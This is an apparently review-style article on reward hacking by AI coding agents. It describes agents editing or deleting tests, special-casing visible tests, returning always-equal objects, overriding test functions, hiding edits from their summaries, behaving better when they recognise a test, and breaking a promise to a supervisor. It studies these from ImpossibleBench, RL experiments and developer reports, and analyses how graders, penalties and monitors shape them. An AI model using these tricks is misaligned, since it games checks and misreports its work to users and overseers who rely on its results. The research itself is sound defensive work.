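False positives were common too. In a random sample of 300 passing patches from later training runs on audited tasks, 87 (29%) were wrong. A patch counted as wrong only if both models labelled it incorrect and a script showed that it changed some behaviour shared by the original code and the reference fix. The two models agreed that 97 patches were correct, and the other 116 remained undetermined, so the true share of wrong patches could be higher. But when the two human labellers checked 15 patches that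 had met this standard, one judged only 10 of them incorrect and the other only 12.

The researchers cleaned the data by dropping flawed tasks or adding the missing requirement to the issue. With one exception, they left the fail-to-pass tests unchanged. In moto-4846, adding one sentence with the expected error message raised the untrained model's successes from zero to seven in eight attempts. The researchers then trained on 512 audited tasks of similar difficulty and compared the results on held-out benchmarks, averaging over three runs.

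| Training data | SWE-bench Verified (397 tasks) | SWE-Bench Pro V2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (the untrained model) | 57.2% | 53.8% |
| Original tasks | 60.2% | 53.5% |
| Original tasks without the never-solved ones | 61.3% | 51.4% |
| Audited tasks | 62.6% | 56.2% |
| Audited tasks with extra tests against false positives | 62.6% | 57.3% |

Training on the audited tasks instead of the original ones raised scores by 2.4 points on the first benchmark and 2.7 on the second. Dropping the never-solved tasks, a common shortcut, did not help on average, which fits the finding that those tasks contribute almost no gradient. The evidence is still thin, because the experiment used one small model and three runs per data set, and the scores from audited and original data overlap on each benchmark taken alone. Only 42 of the 512 audited tasks had a repaired description, so the comparison mostly measures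 the effect of replacing flawed tasks with sound ones.

The extra tests, which covered 143 tasks and caught about a quarter of the false positives in the sample, made no detectable difference. The model barely got better at passing them. The benchmarks could not have shown an improvement in this respect either, because their own tests also accept wrong patches.

### Why the agent cannot tell what went wrong

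The auditors had the hidden tests and the reference fix and could run alternative patches against both, while an agent has only the issue, the repository and the results of the visible tests. In moto-4846, an agent could raise the right exception, confirm this with its own test, and find nothing left to correct. Zhang and colleagues count an assertion as flawed precisely when passing it requires information that neither the issue nor the repository provides, so a more careful search would not have helped.

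The score doesn't help either, because it comes after the agent has stopped work and is 0 for both a wrong algorithm and a differently worded message.

A model can make up for an incomplete task description from memory. In django-14725, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description does not explicitly ask for. OpenAI found that, during the task, GPT-5.2 recalled the parameter from Django's release notes and said that hidden tests would check the new behaviour. This was one of 31 tasks that the model solved although the auditors had considered them almost impossible. Such a pass shows that the model had seen the project's later history.

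When a visible test fails, the agent knows that something is wrong, but the cause could be faulty code, an outdated test, or a broken environment. In *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents handle the second possibility. They gave agents 314 real code changes from ten Java projects and asked which tests needed updating and where new ones were needed. Seven combinations of model and tooling all scored between 45.7% and 49.4% on F1, which combines the share of affected tests an agent finds with the share of its picks that are right.

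The agents did worst, at about 36%, on tests that still pass but no longer check anything useful. One such test in the HTML library jsoup strips out line breaks before it compares two texts, so it kept passing after a change to how the library inserts line breaks. The agents mostly ran the suite and repaired whatever failed, so they had no failure to respond to here. The study treats the developers' own changes as the right answer, so some of the shortfall may be a difference of taste.

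Auditors with full access to the hidden tests can still disagree about whether those tests go beyond the issue. In MONAI-2454, from the SWE-Gym audit, the issue reports that a function mishandles arrays with no dimensions. It traces the fault to a library call and demonstrates it on the plain number 2. The hidden test also runs the function on the plain number 5. One auditing model concluded that the issue concerned only arrays, so a fix limited to arrays was correct and the test covered behavior outside the issue. The other concluded that the issue had named the root cause and that such a fix left it in place. The models debated the case and did not agree.

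## How often agents edit the tests they can see

An agent with write access to a failing visible test can always remove the failure by editing the test. These edits are easy to count because they appear in the diff, but agents make them for at least four reasons.

| Reason for the edit | Example in the duration project | Evidence that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| The task requires an update | A new issue asks for an error on "0m", so the agent changes the old test that expects 0 | The issue calls for the change, and the developers changed the same test |
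| Tidying up | The agent renames a test or merges two duplicates | Every original check is still there |
| A sincere belief that the test is wrong | A typing error in the test requires 130 for "1h30m", and the agent corrects it to 90 | The agent reports the edit, and its reason agrees with the issue |
| Passing without solving the task | The agent changes 90 to 60 after several failed repairs | The new value contradicts the issue, and the agent's final summary leaves the edit out |

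The evidence in the last column can be misleading. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) cites a Reddit user who complained that Claude had deleted a test file to "stay focused". The explanation suggests tidying up, but the deletion also removed failing tests.

An agent's explanation of its code can be just as hard to judge. One task in *ImpossibleBench* is to stop using two outdated names for database settings in Django, but the researchers deliberately altered a test to require that an outdated name take priority. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that satisfied the test and called this backward compatibility. A second model reviewed the transcript for cheating and accepted this explanation. On repository tasks, the two models used as reviewers caught only 42% to 65% of known cheating attempts.

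Experiments that vary the agent's situation give better evidence of motive than a single transcript does. *当AI学会“看人下菜碟”* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体, describes one by Apollo Research and OpenAI. The researchers fine-tuned two copies of a late training checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 on synthetic documents. One copy learned that the company's leaders value honesty but the grader rewards finishing the task, even by lying. The other learned the reverse. In a coding test, each copy had to promise a supervisor not to edit a file that it needed to edit to finish the task. The first copy broke its promise 87% of the time and the second 9%. If the copies had edited the file simply because they believed it needed changing, both would have had the same reason to do so, so the difference suggests that the expected score drove the edits.

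An apparent violation can also come from an unclear instruction. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a chess game that was supposed to measure "your ability". The model used a chess engine in all 20 runs and never disclosed this in its final output. After Hoang defined "your own ability" as what the model can work out for itself, the model used the engine in none of five runs. Five runs is a small sample, and the model's failure to disclose the engine counts against an innocent misunderstanding. Still, an agent told to "make the tests pass" could similarly misread its instructions.

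### Tests that contradict the task

Zhong and colleagues wanted to measure cheating without inferring motives from transcripts. They took solvable tasks and changed the tests to contradict the written instructions. A solution that follows the instructions fails these tests, so any pass is a violation and the pass rate is the cheating rate.

Each task has two versions. The one-off version changes one expected value. In the duration project, it might require 91 minutes for "1h30m" instead of 90. The conflicting version keeps the correct check and adds a contradictory one, so the same input has to give both 90 and 91.

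Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the alterations for tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The researchers ran each altered test on the reference fix and on the unchanged code. If either passed, the alteration had not worked, and they removed it. This eliminated 8.8% of the one-off alterations and 3.4% of the conflicting ones. They also removed tasks whose reference fix failed in their environment, which left 349 tasks in each version. A second collection has 103 tasks per version from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming puzzles that usually need only one function. The researchers did not run the same check on these because LiveCodeBench has no standard solutions.

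The agents could read and edit the altered tests, which included checks that SWE-bench normally withholds. They could submit up to ten times and learned after each attempt which tests had failed. The prompt told them in capital letters not to modify the tests, and to stop if a test was inconsistent with the described behaviour. In this default setting the grader did not restore the test files, so an agent could pass by editing them.

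### What the 2025 models did

Zhong and colleagues tested eight models, all from 2025 or earlier. GPT-5 had the highest pass rates on the repository tasks, at 76% for the one-off versions and 54% for the conflicting ones. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% of the conflicting versions and o3 passed 49%, while the average across all eight models was 38%. GPT-4.1 rarely cheated. More capable models generally cheated more, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7.

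The one-off version may be easier to cheat on because a function can pass a test with a single wrong expected value by returning that value, while no ordinary function can pass two contradictory checks. The type of task mattered even more. GPT-5 cheated only 2.9% of the time on the one-off LiveCodeBench puzzles.

Claude Opus 4 sorted the passing transcripts by method:

- *Editing the tests.* The agent changes the tests despite the instruction.
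- *Changing how values compare.* In one Django task, GPT-5 returned an object that counts as equal to any string, so it matched two different expected values.
- *Keeping a record between calls.* Claude Sonnet 3.7 made a function count its calls and return a different answer on the second one.
- *Special-casing.* In a task from the documentation tool Sphinx, GPT-4.1 wrote code that checks for an attribute name used in the test.

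On the conflicting repository tasks, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder cheated mainly by editing tests, which accounted for over 79% of their passes. GPT-5 and o3 used each of the four methods in more than 14% of their passes. On the one-off tasks, the OpenAI models mostly used special-casing, while the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder again mostly edited the tests.

Combining these shares with the cheating rates gives a rough estimate of how often each model passed by editing the tests. Claude Opus 4.1 passed half of the conflicting tasks, so it passed at least about 40% of them by editing. For GPT-5, editing accounts for at least 14% of the passes and at most 58%, because the three other methods account for at least 42%. GPT-5 therefore passed between 8% and 31% of the tasks by editing. The two models have nearly the same cheating rate, but restoring the tests would cancel most of Claude's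 passes and perhaps fewer than half of GPT-5's.

The design can establish that an agent violated its instructions, but not whether the agent was sincerely correcting a test or trying to pass without solving the task. In one case, an altered scikit-learn test required an object and its copy to refer to different classes. Claude Sonnet 3.7 reversed the check and added a comment that Python classes are singletons, so the two should be the same. It was right, and the edit apparently restored the original check. Zhong and colleagues count this as cheating because the prompt had told the agent to leave the tests alone and stop. This is a fair measure of whether agents follow instructions but weak evidence of dishonesty, and an unknown share of the Claude models' edits may be similar. Code that counts its own calls to satisfy a test is much harder to explain as an honest mistake.

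### The effect of the prompt

The prompt's wording changed the rates a lot, at least on the puzzles. Zhong and colleagues compared four prompts on the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, and all four prohibited changes to the tests.

| Prompt | What it adds to the prohibition |
|---|---|
| A | Implement the function as specified and pass all tests |
| B | Implement the function as specified |
| C | Also point out flawed tests, since a correct implementation matters more than passing them |
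| D | Also stop on finding a flawed test, explain the flaw, and do not shape the code to pass it |

GPT-5 and o3 both cheated more than 85% of the time with prompts A and B. With prompt D, GPT-5's rate fell to 1% and o3's to 33%. The agents therefore needed instructions for what to do when the tests and the specification disagreed, because removing the demand to pass all tests was not enough. The choice of prompt made no statistically significant difference to their performance on the original, solvable puzzles.

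The prompt's wording had a much smaller effect on the repository tasks, where the main results already come from a version of prompt D. Switching to a looser prompt like B raised GPT-5's rate on the conflicting tasks from 54% to 66% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 50% to 55%. Even with strict instructions, both models broke the instructions on about half of these tasks. Restricting access to the tests also helped, as did giving the models a formal way to give up, though the option to give up helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1.

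The agents' tools and the number of submissions they were allowed also affected the rates. On the repository tasks, agents with a fuller set of tools solved more of the original tasks and cheated more on the impossible ones. Agents allowed several submissions could use a failed one to learn what to fix or what to work around. Compared with allowing only one submission, this raised the average pass rate on the original tasks from 80% to 83% and the average cheating rate on the conflicting ones from 33% to 38%.

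### Edits to tests in a training environment

In training, agents work mostly on tasks that are meant to be solvable. In *LEGO-RL*, Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a model with downloadable weights, on repository tasks. They ran it separately in OpenHands SDK, Claude Code and OpenCode, three agent programs that supply a model's tools and manage its prompts. During development, they recorded several ways the reward could go wrong.

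| Behaviour before defences | Incidence |
|---|---|
| Reads the repository's later history | 4.6–20.5% |
| Edits test files | 2.4–19.4% |
| Downloads the reference fix | 1.9% |

The paper gives a range for how often agents edited tests but doesn't explain why the rate varies. Differences between the three agent programs are a plausible cause, because the same model's other behavior varied between them. But the range could also reflect different sets of tasks or stages of development.

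It is also unclear how many of the edits were dishonest. Du and colleagues list them under "shortcut exploitation", but the row is labeled only "Edits test files". That label could also cover legitimate edits, such as adding a useful test to an existing file or changing old tests because a fix requires it, which Mündler and colleagues found some fixes in SWE-bench do. If the count includes such edits, even the low end of the range overstates tampering. The Qwen Team's figure of 3.69%, from a review that looked specifically for tampering, is near that low end, but it comes from a different model and environment, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

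Du and colleagues withhold the grading tests until the agent has finished and revert its edits to test files before scoring, so editing a test no longer changes the reward, whatever the agent's motive. They caution that these defences address the failures they observed and may not stop every other exploit.

### Rates for late-2026 models

OpenAI's and Anthropic's latest models seem far less likely to cheat on complex tasks, according to a report covered in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, December 2026). The figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by Gray Swan, which also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Its reward-hacking benchmark measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios span 11 environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times, according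 to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In the table below, the rates for GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4 come from Gray Swan's summary and the others from Faisal's article.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
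| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These rates cover cheating in general, not just test editing, so the 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra can't be compared directly with the 76% for GPT-5. Gray Swan counts an agent as cheating if it tampers with the scorer, reaches a goal in a way that undermines it, or crosses a boundary. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared build cache deleted a large file another team was still using. The uncertainty is also large, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5.

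Anthropic has published figures closer to those in *ImpossibleBench*, though for models from earlier in 2026. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on the system card (a developer's safety report) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model cheated on 37.5% of impossible coding problems with no special instruction and on 20.0% with a prompt against cheating. The rates for Claude Opus 4.6 were 45.0% and 37.5%. These figures also combine all methods of cheating, but they suggest that the prompt had a larger effect on the newer model.

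Other late-2026 tests give higher rates than Gray Swan's. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used a benchmark of honeypots, which are environments with a planted opportunity to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in about 30%, although both have a rate of 4.1% in Gray Swan's results. A model's rate evidently depends on which opportunities to cheat the benchmark offers. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) note in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that developers' own reports on recent models, including Opus 5.5, still show reward hacking.

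A model may also have a low rate because it recognises that it is being tested. In one honeypot, peralice added a line telling the agent that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring its behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a few days, and peralice calls it very tentative. But if Fable 5.2 can also recognise a test without being told, its measured rates may be lower than its rates in ordinary use.

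Anthropic's own audits make this a reasonable concern. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) draws on the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the audit transcripts, a judge that reviewed readings of the model's internal activity concluded that awareness of being tested had shaped one of the model's choices, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema notes that the card has little information on whether this awareness makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

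### Do impossible tasks exaggerate the ordinary rate?

On an impossible task, an agent can only cheat or fail. On a solvable task, it may pass honestly and have no need to cheat. The rates in *ImpossibleBench* are therefore closer to a measure of what agents do when they can't pass honestly than of how often they cheat on solvable tasks.

As a rough estimate, an agent that solves 80% of ordinary tasks honestly and cheats on 38% of the rest, the average rate on the conflicting tasks, would cheat on 7.6% of all tasks (0.20 × 0.38). The true rate may be lower, because agents mostly get stuck on hard tasks, and Zhong and colleagues found more cheating on the impossible versions of easier tasks. They suggest that on a hard task an agent may need more time to understand the code before it can find a shortcut.

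Results from solvable tasks partly support the objection. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* gives agents multi-step tasks with natural opportunities for shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or tampering with the functions that evaluate the result. Across 13 models, the rate of taking such shortcuts ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for a DeepSeek model. But high rates can also occur when tasks are solvable. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) quotes a finding by the evaluator METR that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts on an early version of MirrorCode, a set of coding tasks. The agent was trying to steal the grading rubric rather than edit tests.

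*ImpossibleBench* includes some evidence from solvable tasks. Zhong and colleagues also ran agents on the original tasks with the tests visible and had models review the transcripts of passing runs. The researchers then read some of the flagged transcripts themselves and found that most showed real cheating, including edited tests and special-casing. This manual check was too limited to give a rate, but it shows that agents also cheat when an honest solution exists.

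In other respects the benchmark may underestimate the problem. It counts only attempts that pass, so an agent that edits a test and still fails does not appear in the cheating rate. The main results also come from the strictest prompts, and many real users give looser ones.

Newer benchmarks avoid the objection by keeping the task solvable. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants exploits in real terminal and coding tasks so that their use can be detected automatically. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) checks directly for edits to the test files, and also uses held-out tests and a model as a judge.

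In ordinary work, a correct fix can break an outdated visible test. This resembles the impossible task, but here updating the test is part of the job. An agent trained or told never to edit tests would leave that work undone, and a simple count of edits would wrongly include the update as a violation.

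## What reinforcement learning teaches about editing tests

A training environment can raise or lower the rate at which released models edit tests. The effect depends on how rollouts that edit tests score compared with other rollouts on the same task, because reinforcement learning has no separate rule about test files.

### Eight attempts at one task

Group-relative methods such as RLOO and GRPO score each attempt against the others at the same task. The version that Du and colleagues use also divides by the spread of the group's rewards:

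A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / (std(r) + δ)

Here r_i is the reward of attempt i, mean(r) and std(r) are the average and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and δ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The division changes the size of an advantage but not its sign, so the example below leaves it out.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at the duration task. Three fix `to_minutes`, two only change the test's expected value from 90 to 60, and three fail without editing the tests.

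| Attempts | Reward from the working copy | Advantage | Reward from the clean copy | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three fix the function | 1 | +0.375 | 1 | +0.625 |
| Two only edit the test | 1 | +0.375 | 0 | −0.375 |
| Three fail without editing | 0 | −0.625 | 0 | −0.375 |

If the grader runs the tests in each agent's working copy, five of the eight attempts pass, the average reward is 0.625, and the update reinforces editing the tests as much as repairing the code. If it runs a clean copy of the tests, three attempts pass and the average is 0.375. The two attempts that edited the tests then score 0.375 below the average, the same as the honest failures.

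Clean grading can still reward a test edit in one case. Suppose one of the three successful agents changed 90 to 60 early on, later found the real fault, and never changed the value back. The grader restores the test, the function passes, and every step of the attempt gets +0.625, including the edit. Three attempts now contain an edit, and their advantages add up to −0.125, so the update still slightly discourages editing. If a second successful agent had done the same, the sum would be +0.5 and the update would encourage editing, even though no edit had changed any score.

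Clean grading therefore keeps test edits from increasing the reward, but it discourages editing only on tasks where attempts with edits succeed less often than attempts without them. On a task that no attempt solves, the update neither encourages nor discourages editing. Agents probably edit tests most often on such tasks, because they run out of honest ways to pass the tests.

### When overwriting the tests pays

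A 2025 experiment tested whether a small model, Qwen3 4B, would learn to use a deliberate loophole. The model worked on medium and hard programming problems from LeetCode, and the environment checked each answer by calling `run_tests()`, a function that held the test cases. If the answer defined its own `run_tests()`, that version replaced the original. The prompt mentioned the function's name but not that the model could replace it.

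Before training, the model exploited the loophole, or tried to, in 0.09% of its answers. The researchers then trained it for 200 steps with 16 answers per puzzle, and it discovered the loophole after about 80 to 100 steps. By the end, about 79% of its answers to held-out puzzles passed only the tests it had written. About 14% more were correct but replaced the function anyway. When the researchers trained the same model on the same puzzles without the loophole, it hacked about 0% of the time.

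The 14% are a real example of what clean grading misses. Those answers didn't need the replacement, but the model had earned full reward during training for answers that contained it. In some runs, this group shrank towards the end as the model stopped solving the puzzles and relied on the replacement alone.

A model might also replace the function because it misunderstands what the function is for. The researchers tested this with two more explicit prompts, one saying that defining the function would override the model's own evaluation and the other explaining how a proper test function should behave. The model learned to hack under both, though the second held the hacking rate to about 21%. They ran each variant only once.

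*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) examines where the habit of editing tests starts. Its environment uses the arithmetic game Countdown, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model receives two files, `solution.py`, which holds the numbers and the target, and `test.py`, which checks the answer. It returns both files, and the training reward comes from running the returned test. A separate check against the original puzzle, which isn't used in the reward, shows whether the answer is right.

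The goal of one puzzle is to make 57 from the numbers 6, 83, 96 and 10. A trained model that found no solution rewrote the check so that it always returned True. Another changed the target to 175, the value of 96 + 83 + 6 − 10.

Khalifa and colleagues trained eight open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. With reinforcement learning alone, only two learned to cheat. The other six got better at the game, even though the loophole was open to them. A plausible reason is that training can only reinforce an edit that a model makes in some attempt, and these six may hardly ever have tried one.

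Developers often fine-tune a model on a stronger model's solutions before reinforcement learning. Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the tests. About 1.2% of these had passed by cheating. They stayed in the data because the filter relied on the same tests that o4-mini could edit.

This preparation was enough to change the outcome for several models that had previously resisted cheating. They still almost never cheated when reinforcement learning began, but they started exploiting the tests within 100 steps. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended with a cheating rate of 96.3%. Llama-3.1-8B's rate stayed near zero after the same preparation, so the effect depends on the model as well as the data.

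The models also cheated in different ways. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rewrote `test.py` in nearly all of its hacks. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to cheat without the fine-tuning, changed the target in `solution.py` every time. A grader that restored only `test.py` would stop the first model but not the second, because the restored test would still receive the altered target.

The result is somewhat less damning because the prompt asked for edited versions of both files, offered a reward only if the test passed, and did not forbid changes to `test.py`. Some edits may have seemed permitted. However, forbidding them may not be enough. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained four open-weight models against an evaluator with known weaknesses and found that prohibitions in the prompt delayed and reduced cheating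 but did not prevent it.

### What carries over to other tasks

Khalifa and colleagues then gave three of the fine-tuned and trained models ordinary programming problems from two benchmarks, HumanEval and LeetCodeDataset. The models could see up to three tests per problem, and the rest were hidden. A language model, gpt-5-nano, judged whether each solution that passed the visible tests had cheated.

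On HumanEval, the share judged to be cheating rose from 3% before any training to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. For Qwen3-8B, it rose from 3% after fine-tuning to 17% after reinforcement learning. On the harder LeetCode problems, the three models ended between 10% and 14%.

Here the models cheated by special-casing the visible tests instead of rewriting the check. For a function that should sum squares, one model wrote separate branches for the two visible inputs and returned 0 for everything else. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a general disposition to exploit the reward rather than one trick. The results fit this conclusion, but the judge's criteria covered only hardcoded answers, so the rates don't measure how often the models also edited tests. The judge's agreement with human labels was moderate to substantial.

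If the conclusion holds, protecting only some environments is a poor compromise, because a model could learn to cheat by editing tests in an unprotected environment and then special-case tests in a protected one.

### When the grader discards the edits

*The Verification Horizon* covers the opposite situation, a hardened environment. The Qwen Team counted suspicious behaviours in Qwen-Turbo's training rollouts and compared each with the pass rate. Across all rollouts, the model solved 59.99% of the tasks.

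| Behaviour | Share of rollouts | Solved | Difference from average (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampering with tests or expected outputs | 3.69% | 47.29% | −12.70 |
| Tampering with the evaluation harness | 8.25% | 41.47% | −18.52 |
| Overfitting to visible tests | 30.00% | 51.62% | −8.37 |
| Choosing a patch with the grader in mind | 8.78% | 56.39% | −3.60 |
| Searching the repository's history for the fix | 21.11% | 56.55% | −3.44 |
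| Looking up the fix in outside sources | 7.03% | 61.69% | +1.70 |
| Retrieving the solution itself | 4.32% | 72.34% | +12.35 |

Rollouts with test tampering passed less than half the time. If edited tests had counted, an agent that removed its failing checks would nearly always have passed, so the low pass rate is good evidence that the hardening worked. Tampering had a very weak negative correlation with success (−0.051), and task difficulty could explain all of it, so these results don't show that tampering lowers success.

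The following invented numbers reproduce the Qwen figures almost exactly, even though tampering has no effect on any attempt:

| Tasks | Attempts | Solved | Attempts with tampering | Solved among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 10,000 | 80% | 135 | 108 (80%) |
| Harder | 10,000 | 40% | 605 | 242 (40%) |
| Together | 20,000 | 60% | 740 (3.7%) | 350 (47.3%) |

Within each row, agents that tampered did exactly as well as agents that didn't. The gap appears only in the totals, because most of the tampering happened on the harder tasks. An agent may also tamper because its repair has already failed.

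The distinction matters for training because group-relative methods compare attempts at the same task. With these invented numbers, clean grading would on average neither encourage nor discourage tampering, despite the 12.7-point gap in the totals. Determining how training in the real environment affects tampering would require comparing tampering and non-tampering attempts within each task, but the published table combines all tasks.

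The label can also cover harmless actions. In one example from the paper, an agent working on a Django bug recalled the instruction not to modify any tests, so it created a separate file to reproduce the bug. It put the file in the project's test folder, and the review counted this as tampering. Some of the other cases in the 3.69% may be equally harmless, but the number is unknown.

### Shortcuts that still pay

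Two behaviours in the table are associated with above-average success, and both involve finding the existing fix instead of writing one. Rollouts in which the agent retrieved the solution itself had a solve rate of 72.34%. A single set of rollouts shows which shortcuts the reward still favoured after the hardening, but it can't show that agents switched from editing tests to retrieving fixes.

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on a model trained with reinforcement learning, describes using a published fix as a recurring failure in repository repair. The model's developers removed leaks from the environments and had a dedicated agent search for any that remained. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) lists changing and deleting tests among the known hacks, but it investigates agents that recover the true fix from the environment.

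The Qwen Team responded with a monitor that checks the full record of each rollout for high-risk steps, such as opening the original pull request or querying the commit that contains the fix, and lowers the reward when it finds one. After each stretch of training, a reviewing agent examines a sample of rollouts for new shortcuts and adds recurring ones to the monitor's list. The team compared models trained with and without the monitor on three versions of SWE-bench. The last row below is the sum of the two rows above it.

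| Average over three benchmarks | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that trigger the monitor | 37.76% | 1.31% |
| Pass the tests and trigger the monitor | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Pass the tests without triggering it | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Pass the tests in total | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The total pass rate fell by almost 8 points, while the clean pass rate rose by 20. A developer who looked only at test results would have picked the model that relied heavily on shortcuts. During the unmonitored run, the pass rate could stay high while clean performance fell sharply.

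This is strong evidence that a penalty can change behaviour on realistic repository tasks. However, the same monitor determined both the penalty and which passes counted as clean, so a pass that used a shortcut the monitor missed would still count as clean. The listed patterns also mainly concern access to existing fixes, so the experiment does not measure the effect of penalising test edits.

### Ignoring, discarding or penalising an edit

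When an agent edits the tests, the environment can grade with the edited version, silently discard the edit and grade with the clean copy, or discard the edit and also lower the reward. The table below applies all three options to the eight attempts from earlier, including the one where the agent both fixed the function and edited the tests. The penalty for any edit is 0.5.

| Attempts | Ignore | Discard | Discard and penalise |
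|---|---|---|---|
| Two fix the function without editing | +0.375 | +0.625 | +0.81 |
| One fixes the function and edits the test | +0.375 | +0.625 | +0.31 |
| Two only edit the test | +0.375 | −0.375 | −0.69 |
| Three fail without editing | −0.625 | −0.375 | −0.19 |

Ignoring edits should teach a model to make them, and both the LeetCode and Countdown experiments bear this out.

Silently discarding test edits should teach a model that editing tests is useless, but not that it is worse than failing honestly. Du and colleagues silently revert such edits, but they report the rate of test editing only from before they added this defence, so their results can't show whether it became less common afterwards. Zhao and colleagues also discard test edits silently, and penalise only looking up the fix.

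The LeetCode experiment comes closest to testing whether a model keeps defining its own test function when doing so brings no extra reward. In one condition, the researchers used the true test results to identify every successful hack and exclude it from training. Hacking stayed low, at 0.9%, but the model kept defining its own test function alongside correct answers, and did so more often as training went on. These responses stayed in the training data because their answers were correct.

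In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout found that even training with perfectly labelled outcomes can increase a model's tendency to hack. They produced the effect on purpose, through a form of context distillation, which trains a model on responses written under a different prompt, so it doesn't show that ordinary clean grading has the same result. But the reasoning behind a correct answer can still be aimed at passing the tests. In an analysis of the training answers, 32% had reasoning that stated this intention.

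A penalty makes an edit earn less reward than an honest failure, so it can discourage editing even on a task that no attempt solves. In the LeetCode experiment, penalising hacks when the true results were available cut the hacking rate to about 0%, and the model solved more puzzles than the one trained without the loophole. In Khalifa and colleagues' environment, penalties brought cheating below 20% while performance at the game kept improving. A strict prohibition in the prompt also suppressed cheating, but performance fell to zero. Larger penalties also reduced cheating outside the game, from 38% to 15% on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on LeetCodeDataset.

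A reduced reward can still reinforce a hack if an honest failure receives less. Khalifa and colleagues reduced a hack's reward from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25, depending on the run, while an honest failure still received 0. This ranks the hack below any correct solution in its group. But in a group with only hacks and failures, the hack still has the highest reward, and dividing by the standard deviation, as in Du and colleagues' formula, cancels the reduction almost entirely. A hack with a reward of 0.25 then has nearly the same advantage as one with a reward of 1. In *ExecCritic*, Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) avoid this by giving 0 for a forbidden test change and 0.1 for a valid patch that fails the test.

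When a detector misses some hacks, the penalty for the ones it catches has to be larger. In one LeetCode run with a simulated detector that was 90% accurate, a caught hack earned a reward of 0.5, the same as a wrong answer in the right format, while a missed hack earned 3.5. A hack therefore earned 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8 on average, more than a wrong answer, and the model learned to hack. The researchers calculated that a larger penalty would have removed the advantage of hacking, but it would also have taken more reward away from legitimate answers flagged by mistake.

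That harm was measurable. At the same detector accuracy, models trained with penalties solved about 2.3 percentage points fewer puzzles than models trained with flagged answers left out. But leaving answers out was less reliable. Hacking rose above 20% in four such runs, compared with one penalty run. In the runs where hacking took hold, detector accuracy also fell by about 16 points during training. The model may have learned to evade the detectors, for instance by writing longer answers, but there were too few runs to be sure.

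Developers can also change the training data or prompts without changing the reward. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheating examples before fine-tuning, cheating stayed near zero, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles, the best result of any condition. Inoculation prompting, which tells the model to use the loophole during training and drops that instruction afterwards, nearly eliminated cheating in their tests, but its results varied widely between runs in the LeetCode experiment. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* describes a related method that generates answers using prompts that discourage misbehaviour, then trains the model on those answers as if the prompts had permitted it. This method prevented models from learning to overwrite evaluation functions.

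### Penalties and honest updates

In the LeetCode and Countdown environments, the model never has a good reason to change the tests, so a file comparison is enough to detect tampering in Countdown. In a real repository, the same comparison would also flag necessary updates to the tests.

Suppose that, in eight attempts at the issue that asks `to_minutes` to raise an error for "0m", two fix the function and update the old test, two fix the function but leave the old test failing, and four do neither. If test edits are silently discarded, all four correct attempts score 0.5 above the average reward. With a penalty of 0.5 for any test edit, the average is 0.375. The attempts that left the old test failing score 0.625 above it, while those that updated the test score only 0.125 above it. With a penalty of 1, the attempts that updated the test fall below the average. Over many such tasks with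 either penalty, a model would learn to leave outdated tests alone.

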